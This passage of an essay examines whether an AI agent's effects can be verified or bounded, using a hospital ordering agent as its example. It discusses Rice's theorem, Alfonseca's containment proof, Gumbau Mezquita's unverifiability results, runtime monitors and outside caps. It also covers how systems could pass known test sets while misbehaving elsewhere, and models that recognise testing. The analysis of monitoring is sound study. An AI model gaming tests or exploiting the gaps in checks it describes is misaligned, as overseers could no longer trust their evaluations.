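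Some of the hospital group's surroundings absorb disturbances and others amplify them. A ward with a week's stock absorbs a late lorry, a miscounted delivery or a strike at the depot. The market for the product amplified a lost contract, because the old supplier had no other large customer and the new one had no spare capacity. Splitting the group's orders between two suppliers would make the market more like the room. The ward's stock protects against delays even if their causes are unforeseen, but it doesn't protect variables that nobody has considered. Extra stock therefore wouldn't have helped with the new boxes, and might have put more of them under the beds.

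People sometimes support the variety argument with a theorem from Roger Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Conant and Ashby proved only that, of all the regulators that perform as well as possible, the simplest responds to each state of the system in one fixed way. They didn't prove that a supervisor must model the whole world to regulate an agent's effects on it, which would be hopeless. A supervisor who only has to keep an outcome within a limit also doesn't need the best possible regulator, as the thermostat shows.

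### Rice's theorem

The last argument concerns the system's program. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem covers properties of behaviour, such as "never places an order above £50,000", but not properties of a program's text, such as "has fewer than 100 lines", which anyone can check.

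Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to harm in a 2021 paper called *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*. The proof is short, and with the hospital group's rule in place of harm it goes like this:

1. Suppose there is a checker that can read any program and always answers correctly whether it will ever place an order above £50,000.
2. Take any program T. Write a new program that runs T with its orders disconnected and then, if T ever finishes, places an order for £60,000.
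3. The new program breaks the rule if T finishes, and keeps it if T runs forever.
4. The checker could therefore tell us whether any program T finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

Replacing the £60,000 order with "harm people" and repeating the same steps shows that no algorithm can examine every possible program in advance and correctly decide which ones are harmful. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that checking a superintelligent system in this way cannot guarantee that it will be contained.

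The proof is sound, but it shows only that no checker can be right about every program. It may still be possible to prove that a particular program is safe. For example, we can tell that a program that adds two numbers and stops will not place any orders, without a method that works for all programs.

It also applies only to checks made before the program runs. "The agent never places an order above £50,000" is a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, so a monitor can enforce it while the program runs. If the group's ordering system rejects anything above £50,000, even the program in the second step will stay within the limit, although no general algorithm could have predicted whether it would attempt a larger order.

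### Finite machines and machines that rewrite themselves

Real computers have finite memories, so in principle someone could check every state a computer could reach. A group of researchers argued in 2025 that developers could avoid undecidability by building AI only from machines that are guaranteed to halt. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that this helps less than it seems to.

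His first reason is that checking every state would take too long. A memory of only 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. His second reason is a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every property expressible in first-order logic, whether it holds in all finite structures. Given enough time, a developer could check one fixed machine, but has no general method for checking every finite machine the system might turn itself into.

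Gumbau Mezquita thinks that, if a widely believed conjecture about computing time is true, no checker for general AI can be sound, complete and fast enough to use in every case. A sound checker never passes an unsafe system, and a complete one passes every safe system.

He then considers systems that rewrite themselves. He proves that, when rewriting can turn some safe programs into unsafe ones, no algorithm can always tell in advance whether a system that passes its check today will keep its safety status after the next rewrite. The proof applies Rice's theorem again, with keeping that status as the property. Developers can therefore rely on a certificate only once the system's behaviour has stopped changing, and he concludes that only "narrow" AI can keep its certificate.

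The proof is more convincing than that conclusion, which depends on an unusual definition of "general". Gumbau Mezquita counts a system as general only if it can keep rewriting itself without restriction. A language model with fixed parameters is already quite general in the ordinary sense, since the same model can buy gloves and plan operating theatres. Its developer could check it once, though the check would have to cover what the model does with the notes and messages it accumulates.

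If the model changes, the group can stop it and repeat the trial. That takes time, and the group may be tempted to let the new version work in the meantime. If the trial takes two weeks and the agent places 100 orders a week, the unchecked agent would place 200 orders before the trial ends.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that having a second AI do the checking doesn't help either, because a supervisor that could fully predict what a general AI will do would have to be just as general, and so would need its own supervisor, and so on. But a supervisor doesn't always need to predict everything the AI will do. A large AI might spend weeks proving that a plan obeys a rule, and a program of a few hundred lines could then check each step of the proof. People could examine that program thoroughly, and it would never have to rewrite itself.

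He also shows that if a checker tests a finite set of inputs at each stage, and passes any system that behaves correctly on all of them, then someone can construct a sequence of systems that pass every time and misbehave on every other input. For example, if the tests at stage t are the inputs from 0 to t, the system at that stage behaves correctly up to t and misbehaves from t + 1 onwards.

Whoever constructs this sequence has to know the tests in advance. If the group draws its tests at random from the agent's real work and keeps them secret, a system that misbehaves on a tenth of that work has about a one in 38,000 chance of passing 100 tests. The result also doesn't cover checkers that read a program's code. It is still a reason for caution about published test sets, especially for models that can recognise when someone is testing them.

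### What a checkable system gives up

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that correctly decides, for every program, whether it behaves safely, but in practice nobody needs one. The theorem allows a checker that answers either "safe" or "not shown to be safe" and never passes an unsafe program. Such a checker may reject safe programs, much as a building inspector may reject a sound house because the owner has lost the drawings. A checker that rejects every program trivially meets this standard. How much a useful one has to reject depends on how people write the programs.

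Some programming languages allow a loop only if the program fixes the number of repetitions before the loop starts. Every program in such a language finishes, so there is no need to check whether it will. Programmers cannot write some programs that would also have finished, but few office tasks would need them.

Gumbau Mezquita regards the drawbacks of several familiar protections as unavoidable sacrifices. A monitor that uses a simple, decidable language blocks actions that the language can't describe. An AI that must attach a proof to every action can't take safe actions whose proofs are too long. One that plans only a few steps ahead misses long-term consequences, and one in a sealed computer can't do much for anyone outside. He is right that these are sacrifices, but how much they matter varies a great deal from one job to another.

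The hospital group could replace the agent's emails with an order form with fields for an approved supplier, a product, a quantity and a price. A simple program could then enforce any clear rule about those fields in a fraction of a second. But the form would have ruled out the 4% saving. As a compromise, the agent could propose new suppliers for a person to approve. This would preserve most of the agent's usefulness but slow it down, and the person would again have to judge what each change of supplier might do.

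The undecidability argument has little to do with the shortage. A perfect program checker would have shown that the agent was about to move its orders to a cheaper supplier, which anyone could already see by reading the order. To predict that other hospitals would run short, the team would have needed a model of the market, and Rice's theorem is not why it lacked one.

### Which bounds the arguments reach

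None of the three arguments rules out a limit on what a system may do if something other than the system enforces it. A bank's cap on the size of an agent's payments, for example, needs no model of the agent's effects, blocks every oversized payment in the same way, and works without predicting what the agent's program will do. The control-loop argument would apply to this cap only if the machinery took over the bank.

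A limit on one named variable is possible when a system corrects errors faster than they grow, as the thermostat does. The control-loop argument is a problem for such a limit if some errors grow and the loop can't detect them. Ashby's law rules out the limit only when the outcomes the regulator can't eliminate don't all fit within it. Rice's theorem rules out a method that correctly predicts the variable for every program, but a guard can often read the variable and act on it.

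If someone proved the weaker of Ellen's two results, it would settle whether a safety case can bound the probability of one named harm, at least for self-sufficient machinery over decades or centuries. Ashby counts outcomes without assigning them probabilities. Rice's theorem is about answers that must always be right, so it doesn't prevent a team from accepting a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong.

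The arguments are strongest against a limit on all effects, including effects nobody has named. Even without its disputed fourth premise, the control-loop argument gives good reason to think that no team could establish such a limit by tracking effects one at a time. Ashby's law implies that supervisors can't have a separate response for each effect, and the example of the ward's spare stock shows that absorbing disturbances works only for a variable somebody has chosen to protect. These arguments don't prove that no such limit exists, since an agent that nobody ever switches on has no effects compared with doing nothing. For an agent that does useful work, the limit would have to come from the budget and the amplification limit, and the group still doesn't know how large an effect one email can have.
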